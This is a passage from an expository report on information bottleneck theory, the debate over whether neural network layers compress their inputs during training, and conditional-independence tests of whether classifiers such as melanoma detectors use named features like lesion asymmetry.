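# How a neural network's use of human-defined features changes during training, and what this shows about compression

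## What it means for a network to use a feature and to compress its input

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Training changes the weights step by step, and so changes which properties of an input affect the output. Researchers can track this by choosing properties that people already understand, such as the shape of a mole or whether a noun is singular, and testing at many points in training whether the output depends on them. According to information bottleneck theory, which Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied to deep networks in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, a good network keeps what helps to predict the answer and drops the rest of its input. This seems to imply that the output will come to depend on only the few properties that matter for the task.

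A network might receive a photograph of a skin lesion and return a score for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Its developers could save a copy of the network after every batch of training images and test whether each copy's score depends on how asymmetric the lesion is. Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) ran this test after every batch, for asymmetry and eleven other features, in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*.

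Such a network consists of layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, its activations. The last layer gives the prediction. During training, the program computes predictions for a batch of images, measures the error against the known diagnoses (the labels), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One pass through all the training images is an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one point in training, so researchers can use a series of checkpoints to run the same test on the network at different stages.

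A human-defined feature is a property of an input that people specify and can compute or annotate without looking inside the network. One example is the asymmetry of a skin lesion, which dermatologists score as part of a checklist. *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, 2021) automates the scoring. The program flips the lesion's outline about an axis, then divides the area the two shapes share by the area they cover together. If the result is above 0.9, the lesion counts as symmetric about that axis. The program tries axes at every whole degree, and the score is the largest number of perpendicular axes that pass (0, 1 or 2), so the most lopsided lesions score 0. A heat map of important pixels cannot show asymmetry, because asymmetry is not located in any one region of the image. Features can also come from outside the image,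 such as the patient's age, which is taken from the medical record, although body hair in the photograph may hint at it.

### Present, encoded and used

People who say that a network "has learned asymmetry" may mean several things. The feature may be present in the photographs, whether or not anyone trains a network on them. For example, the lesions differ in asymmetry, and melanomas may be lopsided more often than harmless moles. The feature may be encoded, meaning that someone could recover it from a layer's activations. Or the network may use the feature, meaning that its predictions depend on asymmetry.

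A network can encode a feature without using it. In a made-up example, the input is two fair coin flips, A and B, each 0 or 1, and the correct label is A. The hidden layer has two units, one that copies A and one that copies B. The output unit multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0. Anyone who reads the hidden layer can recover B without error, but changing B never changes the output.

Something close to that network arises in practice. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task because it never varied. They could still recover tense from the networks' activations about as well as from those of networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors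 used at the start of training, though some remained when training started from random vectors.

Even information about the label can go unused. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, notes that a layer may contain everything needed to identify the correct class, but the network still classifies poorly if later layers cannot extract that information.

### Probes, dependence tests and interventions

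The usual test of encoding is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a feature from a network's activations without changing the network. For example, *Representation in large language models* (2025) suggests testing whether the first hidden layer of a translation network encodes the language of its input by feeding that layer's activations to a probe that must answer "English" or "French". If the probe's error stays high, it has not found this information. If the error falls, the information is present in a form that the rest of the network could use, but this does not show that the network uses it.

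A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys the options. One is to run the same probe on a network with random weights, since a probe can decode a good deal even from random layers. Studies of training already have this baseline if they save a checkpoint before the first step. To account for probes that memorise their training examples, researchers also shuffle the feature's values, train a second probe on the shuffled version, and subtract its accuracy from that of the first.

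Researchers disagree about how powerful the probe should be. Some want linear probes, because a complex one may compute the feature itself. Others, as Belinkov reports, argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information in the layer. The melanoma case shows a problem with the second view. The photograph fully determines the asymmetry score, so a strong enough probe could compute it from the pixels, and the score would count as encoded before the network had done anything. In practice, saying that a layer encodes a feature means that a particular kind of probe can extract it. Researchers can also do the reverse and predict the activations from a list of named features, which *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls an encoding probe.

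None of this shows that a network uses a feature. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a feature must be extractable for the network to use it, but that being extractable is not enough. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. That seems right as a rule of thumb, provided the probe was strong enough to find the feature.

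A second kind of evidence is statistical dependence between the feature and the prediction, which can be measured without the activations. A plain correlation is not enough, because if melanomas are more often lopsided, any accurate classifier will give lopsided lesions higher scores on average, even one that uses only colour. Reimers and colleagues therefore test whether the score still varies with asymmetry among lesions that share a diagnosis, first among melanomas only and then among harmless moles only. If it does, they infer that the network uses the feature. The method needs only feature values, predictions and labels, so it takes little enough computation to repeat at every checkpoint. It can mislead when features are correlated with each other. If lopsided melanomas also tend to have more colours, a network that responds only to colour may seem to use asymmetry. Penzel and colleagues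 accept that the test detects a flow of information between feature and prediction and cannot establish that changing the feature would change the prediction.

Only an intervention can establish that a network uses a feature. Researchers change the feature in the input, or alter the activations that encode it, and measure how the output changes. In one method, which Belinkov describes, they train a series of linear probes for a property and remove from the activations each direction that the probes rely on. If performance on the original task does not drop, the network did not need what they removed. Changing only one thing at a time is difficult, however. In a photograph, nobody can make a lesion more symmetric without also altering its outline. Removing directions from a layer may also do damage regardless of what those directions encode, so experimenters remove the same number of random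 directions for comparison, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts.

### Counting information in bits

The theory of compression needs a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty of a variable in bits:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and the pair (A, B) has 2 bits. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about the other:

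I(U;V) = H(U) + H(V) − H(U,V)

For the two flips this is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, because they are independent. Write X for the whole input (A, B) and Y for the label, which equals A. Then I(X;Y) = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit, because the input determines the label. In general, mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the variables are independent, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

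Conditional mutual information asks how much U and V reveal about each other to someone who already knows W:

I(U;V|W) = H(U,W) + H(V,W) − H(W) − H(U,V,W)

(Penzel and colleagues mistakenly print a plus sign before the last term.) When the quantity is zero, U and V are conditionally independent given W. The test on the melanoma network has this form, with the feature as U, the prediction as V and the diagnosis as W.

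Suppose a half-trained version of the coin network answers 1 only when A and B are both 1. It always answers 0 when the label is 0, whatever B is. When the label is 1, its answer equals B, so the two share one bit of information. Each label occurs half the time, so the conditional mutual information between B and the prediction, given the label, is half a bit, and the test correctly shows that the network uses B. Once the network has learned to answer A, the conditional mutual information drops to zero.

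The same calculation gives zero for feature A at both stages, even though the network plainly uses A, because the label already determines A. The test therefore cannot detect the use of a feature that coincides with the label.

Conditioning can also make independent variables dependent. Xie, in lecture notes for a course at Duke University, gives the example of two independent coin flips conditioned on their sum. If the sum is 0 or 2, both flips are already known, so neither adds information about the other. If the sum is 1, knowing one flip determines the other. On average, once the sum is known, each flip gives half a bit of information about the other.

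By the data processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If a layer T₂ depends on the input only through an earlier layer T₁, then I(X;T₂) ≤ I(X;T₁), and the same holds for information about the label. Tishby and Zaslavsky conclude that later layers in a network cannot recover label information that an earlier layer has lost. The inequality compares layers at a single checkpoint, so it does not imply that any layer's information falls during training.

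We can use these tools to describe what an ideal layer would hold. The table lists some possible contents of a layer T in the coin network.

| What T holds | I(X;T), bits about the input | I(T;Y), bits about the label | Can a probe read B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | yes |
| A only | 1 | 1 | no |
| B only | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Whether A and B differ | 1 | 0 | no |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | no |

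A layer is a sufficient statistic for the label if it keeps all the information that the input has about it, here 1 bit. Both "A and B" and "A only" qualify. A minimal sufficient statistic does so with the fewest bits about the input, which leaves "A only". Since real networks may be unable to reach this ideal, Tishby and Zaslavsky relax it to a trade-off, in which the best layer minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

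where β sets the price of losing label information. For the coins, "A and B" scores 2 − β, "A only" scores 1 − β, and a constant scores 0. When β is above 1, keeping A alone wins. Below 1, the best layer is one that holds nothing. Plotting the two information columns against each other through training gives the information plane, the main exhibit in the argument over whether networks really move towards this ideal.

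The fourth row shows an exception to the rule that a layer must encode a feature for the network to use it. If a layer encodes only whether A and B differ, and the network outputs that value, then flipping B always flips the output, but no probe can read B from that layer. The rule is reliable when a layer carries features separately, but less reliable once an earlier layer has combined them.

### What "compression" refers to

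In information bottleneck theory, compression is a fall in I(X;T) during training. The coin network's hidden layer would compress by going from "A and B" to "A only", which loses 1 bit. The fall alone does not make the layer better, because going from "A and B" to "B only" also loses 1 bit but discards the answer.

Others mean something geometric, the drawing together of activations for inputs of the same class. This is clustering. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, measure it by adding the spreads of two classes and dividing by the squared distance between their centres:

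(Varᵢ + Varⱼ) / ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²

They average this over pairs of classes, and small values mean tight, well-separated clusters. Suppose a layer has a single unit with the activation 10A + B. Its possible values are 0 and 1 for one class and 10 and 11 for the other. If training shrinks the second term to 0.01B, the clusters tighten and the measure falls by a factor of 10,000. But the four values remain distinct, so the layer still holds 2 bits of information about the input.

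Adding random noise with a typical size of 0.1 to the activation makes 0 and 0.01 almost impossible to tell apart, so about one bit of information remains. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that one noisy neuron's information about the input is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that stay distinguishable. With noise, tighter clusters therefore mean fewer bits. But Adilova and colleagues use a toy model to show that heavy noise can also lower the information without tightening the clusters.

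Penzel and colleagues use "compression" in a further sense. They describe a narrowing of feature usage to fewer, mostly relevant features as "a form of representation compression", which this report calls concentration. They track it by relative feature usage, the share of a fixed list of features that a test identifies as used at one point in training. They link it to the theory by noting that a conditional independence test checks whether a mutual information is zero. This is correct, but the quantities differ because their test concerns one named feature and the final prediction, while information compression concerns the whole input and a layer.

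The coin network can come to use fewer features while its hidden layer keeps all the information about the input. Suppose the hidden unit holds 10A + 0.01B throughout training. Early on, the network outputs 1 only for the highest of the four possible values, so its output depends on both flips. Later, it outputs 1 for any value above 5, so its output depends only on A. Whether fewer bits, tighter clusters and fewer used features occur together in networks that people actually train is an open question that has to be answered by measurement, because the definitions don't settle it.

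## The information plane of a small network and the dispute over compression

The best-known attempt to measure compression used a network of a few dozen units. In 2017 two researchers tracked every layer during training and reported that the layers lost information about the input for most of that time. Others have since disputed whether this information loss was real, what caused it, and whether it helps a network generalise, meaning predict well on inputs outside its training data.

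### What the theory asks of each layer

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek devised the trade-off I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) in 1999, as a general way to summarise one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. The best summary T assigns an input x to a state t with probability

p(t|x) = p(t) / Z(x;β) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when x and t imply the same label probabilities and grows the more those probabilities differ. Z makes the probabilities of the states t add up to 1 for each input. The formula assigns each input mostly to states with similar label probabilities, and a higher β makes this preference stricter. An ideal layer for the melanoma task would therefore record a lesion's asymmetry only to the extent that asymmetry changes the probability of melanoma.

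Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed to hold each layer of a deep network to this standard, treating the layer before it as the input. They defended the demand for compression with a bound on how far the label information measured in n training examples can lie from its true value. The bound is of the order of

K |Y| / √n

where |Y| is the number of labels and K, the effective number of states of the layer, is about 2 to the power I(X;T). Take two labels and 3,500 examples, and ignore constant factors. A layer with 12 bits about the input gives about 140, which guarantees nothing, because the label itself carries only 1 bit. A layer with 2 bits gives about 0.14.

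The bound limits the error of a compressed layer, but it does not establish Tishby and Zaslavsky's conclusion that networks must compress to generalise. A layer that keeps everything may still do well, because its actual error can be near zero even when the worst case is 140.

### Two phases in 4,096 inputs

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested the proposal on a task with few enough inputs to enumerate. Each of the 4,096 possible inputs is a pattern of 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. The label depends only on properties of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere is rotated. The patterns fall into 64 groups, each made up of patterns that are rotations of one another. A layer that recorded only the group would therefore keep everything relevant to the label in at most 6 bits, compared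 with 12 for the full input. The two labels are about equally common, and the input carries about 0.99 bits of information about the label.

The network's layers have 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Later replications treat the 12 as inputs, the 2 as outputs and the five layers between them as hidden layers. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Training used stochastic gradient descent, whose steps are noisy because each batch is chosen at random. Training did not explicitly reward simpler weights.

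To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the activation range, −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with its bin number. A layer of three units then has 30³ = 27,000 possible states. They ran all 4,096 patterns through the network, counted which states occurred with which inputs and labels, and computed I(X;T) and I(T;Y) from the counts. They repeated this for 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples, and averaged the resulting curves because they looked alike.

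In networks trained on 85% of the patterns, the layers' average positions on the information plane first moved up for a few hundred epochs, as the layers gained information about the label. After this fitting phase came a compression phase, in which the layers drifted left for thousands of epochs. They lost information about the input, while their label information mostly kept growing. In networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed much of the label information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby likened this to overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training data.

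They attributed compression to the noise in gradient descent. At around epoch 350, the average gradient became smaller than its variation between batches. They argued that the weights then change almost at random, spreading as widely as low training error allows. They held that this also maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once T is known. Since I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) and H(X) is fixed, the layer's information about the input must fall. They believed this process is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep networks.

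They also concluded that if a huge number of weight settings perform about equally well, the meaning of a single neuron may be an accident of one training run. This is a reason to test named features against a network's predictions, which do not depend on how the computation is divided among neurons.

### What bins do to a saturated unit

A network without internal noise always gives the same activations for the same input, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T), the entropy of the layer's states. The measured value therefore depends on the bins, which determine how many states count as distinct.

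Suppose a single unit computes tanh(wx), where w is its weight and the input x is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives the input 3 bits of entropy. The weight grows during training, as weights often do, and the experimenter sorts the unit's outputs into ten bins of width 0.2. The last column repeats the calculation for a ReLU unit, which outputs wx when that is positive and 0 otherwise, using as many bins of width 0.2 as its outputs need.

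| Weight w | tanh(wx) for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Binned information, tanh | Binned information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.29, 0.54, 0.72, 0.83 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | 0.76, 0.96, 0.995, 0.999 | 1.8 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 0.96, 0.9993, 0.99999, 0.9999998 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With a small weight, all positive inputs share one bin and all negative inputs share another. At w = 0.3 every input has its own bin. At w = 2 the tanh unit has saturated, meaning its outputs are close to −1 or 1, and the bins separate inputs only by sign. The unit seems to fit and then compress, but its eight outputs stay distinct throughout, so its true information is 3 bits in every row. The ReLU unit actually loses a bit by mapping the four negative inputs to zero, but this happens at the start, and its binned information never falls.

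The same reasoning applies to whole layers. Random weights almost never give two different inputs the same sums, and tanh never gives two different sums the same output. Each of the 4,096 patterns therefore produces its own activations in every layer, and I(X;T) stays at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training. If the input is continuous, the true value is generally infinite, because every further decimal place of T adds information about X.

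Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, confirmed this on the 2017 task. When they used bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the smallest layers near the output compressed, very late in training, once tanh had saturated so far that different values were stored as the same number. The 2017 curves showed a fall in the information that survives rounding to 30 levels, but the network itself does not do that rounding.

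### ReLU networks, noise and generalisation

Saxe and colleagues first reproduced both phases with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which is more common in practice, and divided the range of activations that occurred during training into 100 equal bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Softsign, which levels off at both ends but more gently than tanh, gave modest compression, while softplus, a smoothed ReLU, gave none.

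They also measured the tanh network with different bins, spaced evenly in the sum that enters each unit instead of in its output. This puts many more bins near −1 and 1, where a saturated unit's values lie. With these bins, most layers no longer showed compression. This is better evidence than the comparison with ReLU because the network and its training stayed the same.

The two sides argued in public while Saxe and colleagues' paper was under review, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck*. In a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused Saxe and colleagues of estimating mutual information incorrectly and presented a ReLU network that showed two phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators, one that adds noise to the activations and one based on distances between neighbouring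 points, and still found no compression in ReLU layers. Noshad and colleagues later applied their own estimator to the disputed ReLU network and saw both phases.

The claim that noise causes compression held up less well. Saxe and colleagues trained networks on the whole training set at every step, which removes the randomness from gradient descent. The tanh networks still compressed, and the ReLU networks still did not. The shift from large average gradients to large scatter also occurred in networks that never compressed. Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random wandering may spread the weights widely across many training runs, but the weights from any one run need not leave the most uncertainty about the input.

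Compression did not reliably accompany good generalisation either. The ReLU network generalised well without compressing, while a tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed but overfitted. To rule out errors from binning, Saxe and colleagues also studied linear networks, in which each layer only computes weighted sums. For these networks, a formula gives the information exactly if the inputs are normally distributed and the analyst adds noise of a fixed size to the activations. One such network generalised well and another overfitted badly, and neither compressed.

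A further argument in their appendix matters for anyone who hopes to read feature usage from the information plane. Take a network that computes w₂w₁x. Dividing w₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 leaves every output unchanged. If x has a variance of 1 and the analyst adds noise with a variance of 0.01 to the hidden unit, the unit's information about x is

½ log₂(1 + w₁²/0.01)

This is 3.3 bits when w₁ = 1 and 0.5 bits when w₁ = 0.1, so the second network appears far more compressed. But any test of feature usage based on the predictions must give the same result for both networks.

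### Losing irrelevant inputs while total information grows

Saxe and colleagues tested whether networks that generalise without compressing still discard some information, using a task with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs. A "teacher" network generated the labels and gave the irrelevant inputs a weight of zero, so they had no effect on the labels. They trained a linear network on these examples in batches of five and computed its hidden layer's information about each group of inputs separately.

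The layer's information about the relevant inputs rose strongly, while its information about the irrelevant inputs grew at first and then shrank. Total information about the input showed no compression phase. The irrelevant information shrank while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, so its compression was not a separate phase.

A single unit is enough to see how this can happen. Let it hold T = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + noise, where x₁ is relevant, x₂ is irrelevant, both have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.01. The unit's information about the whole input and about x₂ alone is

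I(X;T) = ½ log₂[(a² + b² + 0.01) / 0.01]

I(x₂;T) = ½ log₂[(a² + b² + 0.01) / (a² + 0.01)]

If both weights, a and b, are 0.3 early in training, the unit has 2.1 bits of information about the input and 0.46 bits about x₂. If a is 1 and b is 0.05 later in training, the information about the input rises to 3.3 bits, while the information about x₂ drops to 0.002 bits. The total rises because the unit gains far more information about x₁ than it loses about x₂.

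This result bears more directly on human-defined features than anything else in the dispute. A network can concentrate on the relevant properties of its input while I(X;T) rises, so the absence of a compression phase is not evidence against concentration. The experiment is a limited model of real features because its inputs are independent of each other, whereas a lesion's asymmetry and colours may be correlated. It also measures what a layer encodes rather than what the network uses.

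### Estimators that follow the activations

The 100 bins that Saxe and colleagues used for ReLU could hide changes in layers with small activations. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activation can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. Bins wide enough for the largest values can therefore put all the activity of a layer with small activations into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead set the bin edges separately for each layer and epoch, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. In a second method, they added noise in proportion to the layer's largest activation. The two methods gave closely matching results.

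Chelombiev and colleagues trained 50 networks for each activation function on the 2017 task. The ReLU networks differed only in their random starting weights, yet some compressed and then fitted, some only fitted, and some did neither. Their average showed almost no movement, so it describes few individual ReLU networks, although averaging had worked well for Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's tanh networks. Some other functions that do not saturate at both ends compressed on average, though tanh compressed most. Chelombiev and colleagues therefore rejected the claims that compression requires saturation and that all networks compress.

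L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, made ReLU networks compress strongly late in training, while their test accuracy kept improving. But across networks, compression of the hidden layers did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Only compression of the output layer did, and an output layer that separates two classes cleanly contains little information besides the class.

Adaptive bins solve one problem but create another, because the bins change along with the values they sort. In the eight-input example above, four adaptive bins would hold two inputs each, so the measured information would be 2 bits at every weight instead of falling from 3 bits to 1. Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their estimators rigorously.

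### Noise inside the network, and clusters

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld and colleagues removed the arbitrary choice of bins by adding noise, a small random number, to every hidden unit's output, both in training and in use. I(X;T) is then finite and describes what the next layer receives. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, networks with a noise level of 0.05 made 50 errors on average, as many as networks without noise. At a level of 0.5, they made about 2,200.

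A single noisy tanh unit shows how compression arises in this setting. Goldfeld and colleagues gave it the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from one class and 3 from the other. With a weight near zero, all four produce the same blurred output. As the weight grows, the four outputs separate and the information rises. Then the three outputs from the same class reach the lower limit of tanh one after another and merge, and the information dips at each merger, at around epochs 1,000 and 10,000.

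The 2017 network behaved the same way when noise was added to its units. In its fifth layer, information rose until epoch 28, while the activations for different inputs spread out. By about epoch 80, the activations had begun to form clusters, mostly of one class each, and the information fell. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a constraint that kept its weights from growing in the way that causes saturation. The clusters did not tighten, and compression almost disappeared. This version classified 98% of test cases correctly, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. The compressing network's test error began to rise around epoch 3,200, while its later layers were still losing information.

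In networks without noise, they found that the binned entropy also depends on clustering, because points occupy fewer bins as they gather and more as they spread out. They therefore interpreted the earlier experiments as having measured a real geometric change, since the true information could not have fallen.

This explains much of the disagreement between estimators, but the link between I(X;T) and clustering also depends on the amount of noise. Heavy noise makes points of the same class hard to tell apart even before they cluster. Tighter clustering then has no measurable effect on I(X;T), which only rises as the classes move apart.

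Clustering becomes stronger from layer to layer. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST and compared distances between images of the same digit with distances between images of different digits. In the raw pixels, the two ranges overlapped heavily. The first two layers, whose units each take input from only a small region of the image, barely reduced the overlap. In the third and fourth layers, the within-class distances had already separated from the between-class distances after one epoch of training. Binned estimates of information did not show this clustering because, even with only two bins per unit, nearly every one of the 10,000 test images had its own state in every layer, so the entropy stayed at its maximum.

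Researchers call the extreme form of clustering neural collapse. Late in training, the last hidden layer's activations for each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes move to equal distances from each other. In a complete collapse, the layer would encode only the class, so no probe could recover a feature that varies within a class. If the collapse is incomplete, the feature may still have a small effect on the activations that a probe can read, as in the earlier example of a unit that holds 10A + 0.01B.

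### Exact values in networks with few levels

By 2020, published results disagreed about whether compression occurs. Lorenzen and colleagues, drawing on a table in Geiger's review, list six studies that observed a compression phase, six that did not, and nine with mixed results. They repeated the basic experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins and got very different results for the same network. With 30 bins, a ReLU network appeared to gain information about the label from one layer to the next, which is impossible under the data processing inequality.

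To solve this, they trained networks that rounded every activation to one of 256 values during training before passing it on. Because the rounding was part of the network's operation, they could compute the entropy of its states without choosing bins.

On the 2017 task, averaged over 50 runs, the output layer fitted and then compressed with both tanh and ReLU. Only the last hidden layer compressed, and only with tanh. The other tanh hidden layers stayed almost constant near their maximum, while the ReLU hidden layers were below their maximum but did not compress. The 2017 finding was therefore not just an artefact of binning, but it held for far fewer layers than the original curves suggested. Saxe and colleagues were right about ReLU.

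On handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues trained a narrow network with layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 ReLU units. Small compression phases appeared at around epoch 1,500, but the narrow layers limited accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but their information stayed at its maximum in every layer except the last, so the information plane was uninformative for them.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, doubt that such values are exact. Counting states works only if there are enough examples to fill them. Suppose a layer has 20 independent units, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its true entropy is 20 bits, but in a sample of 1,000 inputs almost every observed state occurs only once, so the estimate is about log₂ 1,000, or 10 bits. If the true entropy fell to 15 bits, the estimate would hardly change. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate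 that a layer of eight units with 256 levels each would need about 10³⁵ samples.

This objection applies to the digit images, which are a sample of all the digits people might write. Even the two-unit layer has 65,536 possible states, nearly as many as there are images in the data set. The objection does not apply to the 2017 task, because its 4,096 patterns are all the possible inputs, so counting them gives the true entropy.

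Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks whose measured units output only 0 or 1, and mostly restricted their analysis to layers of ten units or fewer. They used the 2017 task and three sets of images. Compression was common, with the final information about the input at least 25% below its peak in a large majority of the experiments. One network trained on digits ended only slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that its last hidden layer had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit. This measure of compression is loose because it counts any fall from the peak, and in the networks they show in detail the peak came in the first epoch. Binary units start with high information because random weights scatter their activations over many patterns, whereas small random weights leave all tanh activations near zero and in a few bins.

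Whether compression predicts better generalisation varies with the task and the architecture. Nothnagel and Geiger varied the penalty on large weights and correlated each layer's final information about the input with accuracy on data held back from training. Of the 19 correlations they report, 12 were significantly positive, meaning that more compressed layers went with lower accuracy. Four were significantly negative and three were unclear. The coefficients ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. More compressed layers can go with lower accuracy partly because the information they lose may be about the answer, as when a heavy penalty stops a network from learning. This is the most careful test so far of whether compression predicts generalisation in small networks with binary units.

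Theorists still study the link between compression and generalisation. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove a mathematical relation between the information bottleneck and generalisation error. Such a proof can show that compression helps without showing that networks need it. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) still lists the ReLU networks that generalised without a compression phase as a difficulty for the original theory. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) extends the idea of training as lossy compression to language models.

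### Recovering the input of large image networks

Most of these experiments used networks far smaller than those in practical use. To study larger ones, Wickstrøm and colleagues developed an estimator based on similarities between activations. They observed both fitting and compression in VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, as Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) report in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. Their estimates satisfied the data processing inequality in all but one layer.

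Spiridonov and colleagues themselves replaced mutual information with a quantity that is easier to measure. An image classifier of this kind applies its filters to one small patch at a time. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch that enters the layer from the numbers that leave it. The score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The procedure was then repeated with random weights in the layer and the same input patches. The difference between the two scores indicates how training changed the layer.

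Spiridonov and colleagues examined nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and four trained on smaller image sets. In 10 of the 13, the trained weights preserved less of the input on average than random weights did. The difference ranged from −0.10 in AlexNet to +0.04 in a version of ResNet18. Several networks differed from random by less than 0.01, which they consider too small to interpret. The direction of the difference also varied between layers of the same network. In SqueezeNet, layers that reduce the number of channels preserved more of the input with trained weights than with random ones, while layers that combine neighbouring pixels preserved less.

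To find out which aspects of the trained weights mattered, they copied one property at a time into a random layer. Matching how often each trained unit is silent lowered the score in all 13 networks, while copying the directions in which the trained filters respond raised it in 11. Training thus seems to help reconstruction by pointing the filters at the parts of the input that vary most, and to hurt it by making units respond more selectively.

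A layer can allow worse reconstruction and still carry more information. Spiridonov and colleagues compared reconstruction with mutual information in a simplified model of four ResNet18 layers, where they could calculate the information exactly. In three of the layers, the trained filters carried less information than random ones at every noise level, for example 206 bits against 261. In two of those three, the trained filters still allowed better reconstruction when the noise was low. Reconstruction depends mainly on keeping the directions in which patches vary most, while mutual information also counts faint detail.

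The study compares trained networks with random ones and includes no checkpoints in between, so it cannot show whether the layers lose information early in training, late or gradually. It also does not identify what information they lose, because the decoder's score combines all the variation in a patch, whether or not it matters for the label.

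## Testing whether a classifier uses a named feature

None of the quantities on the information plane refers to a particular property of the input. To find out whether a network relies on asymmetry or age, researchers have to name the property, compute it for every image and compare it with the network's predictions. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Reimers, Runge and Denzler proposed a way to do this without access to weights or activations. The main obstacle is that a feature and a prediction may vary together only because both vary with the label.

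### The missing arrow in the causal graph

Reimers and colleagues describe supervised learning as a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of other variables and random noise. An arrow runs from each variable to whatever it helps to determine. Their graph has six variables:

- the ground truth, meaning the correct label of a case
- the training set
- the weights, which the training procedure computes from the training set
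- the feature of interest
- all other features of the input that are independent of it
- the prediction, which the network computes from its weights and some of the features

One chain of arrows runs from the ground truth through the training set and the weights to the prediction. The ground truth also has arrows to both groups of features, because melanomas and moles differ in many ways. The network must use something in the image, so an arrow runs from the other features to the prediction. It is unknown whether an arrow also runs from the feature of interest to the prediction.

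The test uses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or something else causes both. Suppose asymmetric lesions tend to get higher melanoma scores. The score cannot cause the asymmetry, because the network computes the score after the photograph is taken. So either the network uses asymmetry, or the label causes both the asymmetry and the score.

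A classifier's score can correlate with a feature it doesn't use, because both correlate with the label. In an invented example, 80 of 100 melanomas are lopsided, but only 20 of 100 moles are. A network that responds only to colour gives melanomas an average score of 0.9 and moles 0.1, whatever their shape. Lopsided lesions then average 0.74 and symmetric ones 0.26. Among melanomas alone, lopsided and symmetric lesions both average 0.9.

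Reimers and colleagues therefore hold the label fixed. If the feature and the prediction are still dependent among cases with the same label, the label cannot explain the dependence as a common cause, so they conclude that the causal graph has an arrow from the feature to the prediction. With F for the feature, P for the prediction and Y for the label, the condition is that the conditional mutual information I(F;P|Y) is positive.

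### A box, a cross and seven patterns

Nobody knows for certain which features a large network uses, so Reimers and colleagues first tried the method on a network where they could check the answer. The network had to tell images of a box from images of a cross. Dark pixels had the value 0 and light pixels 0.9, with random noise between 0 and 0.1 added to every pixel. Seven patterns of two by three pixels occur in the box but not in the cross, so detecting any one of them is enough to solve the task.

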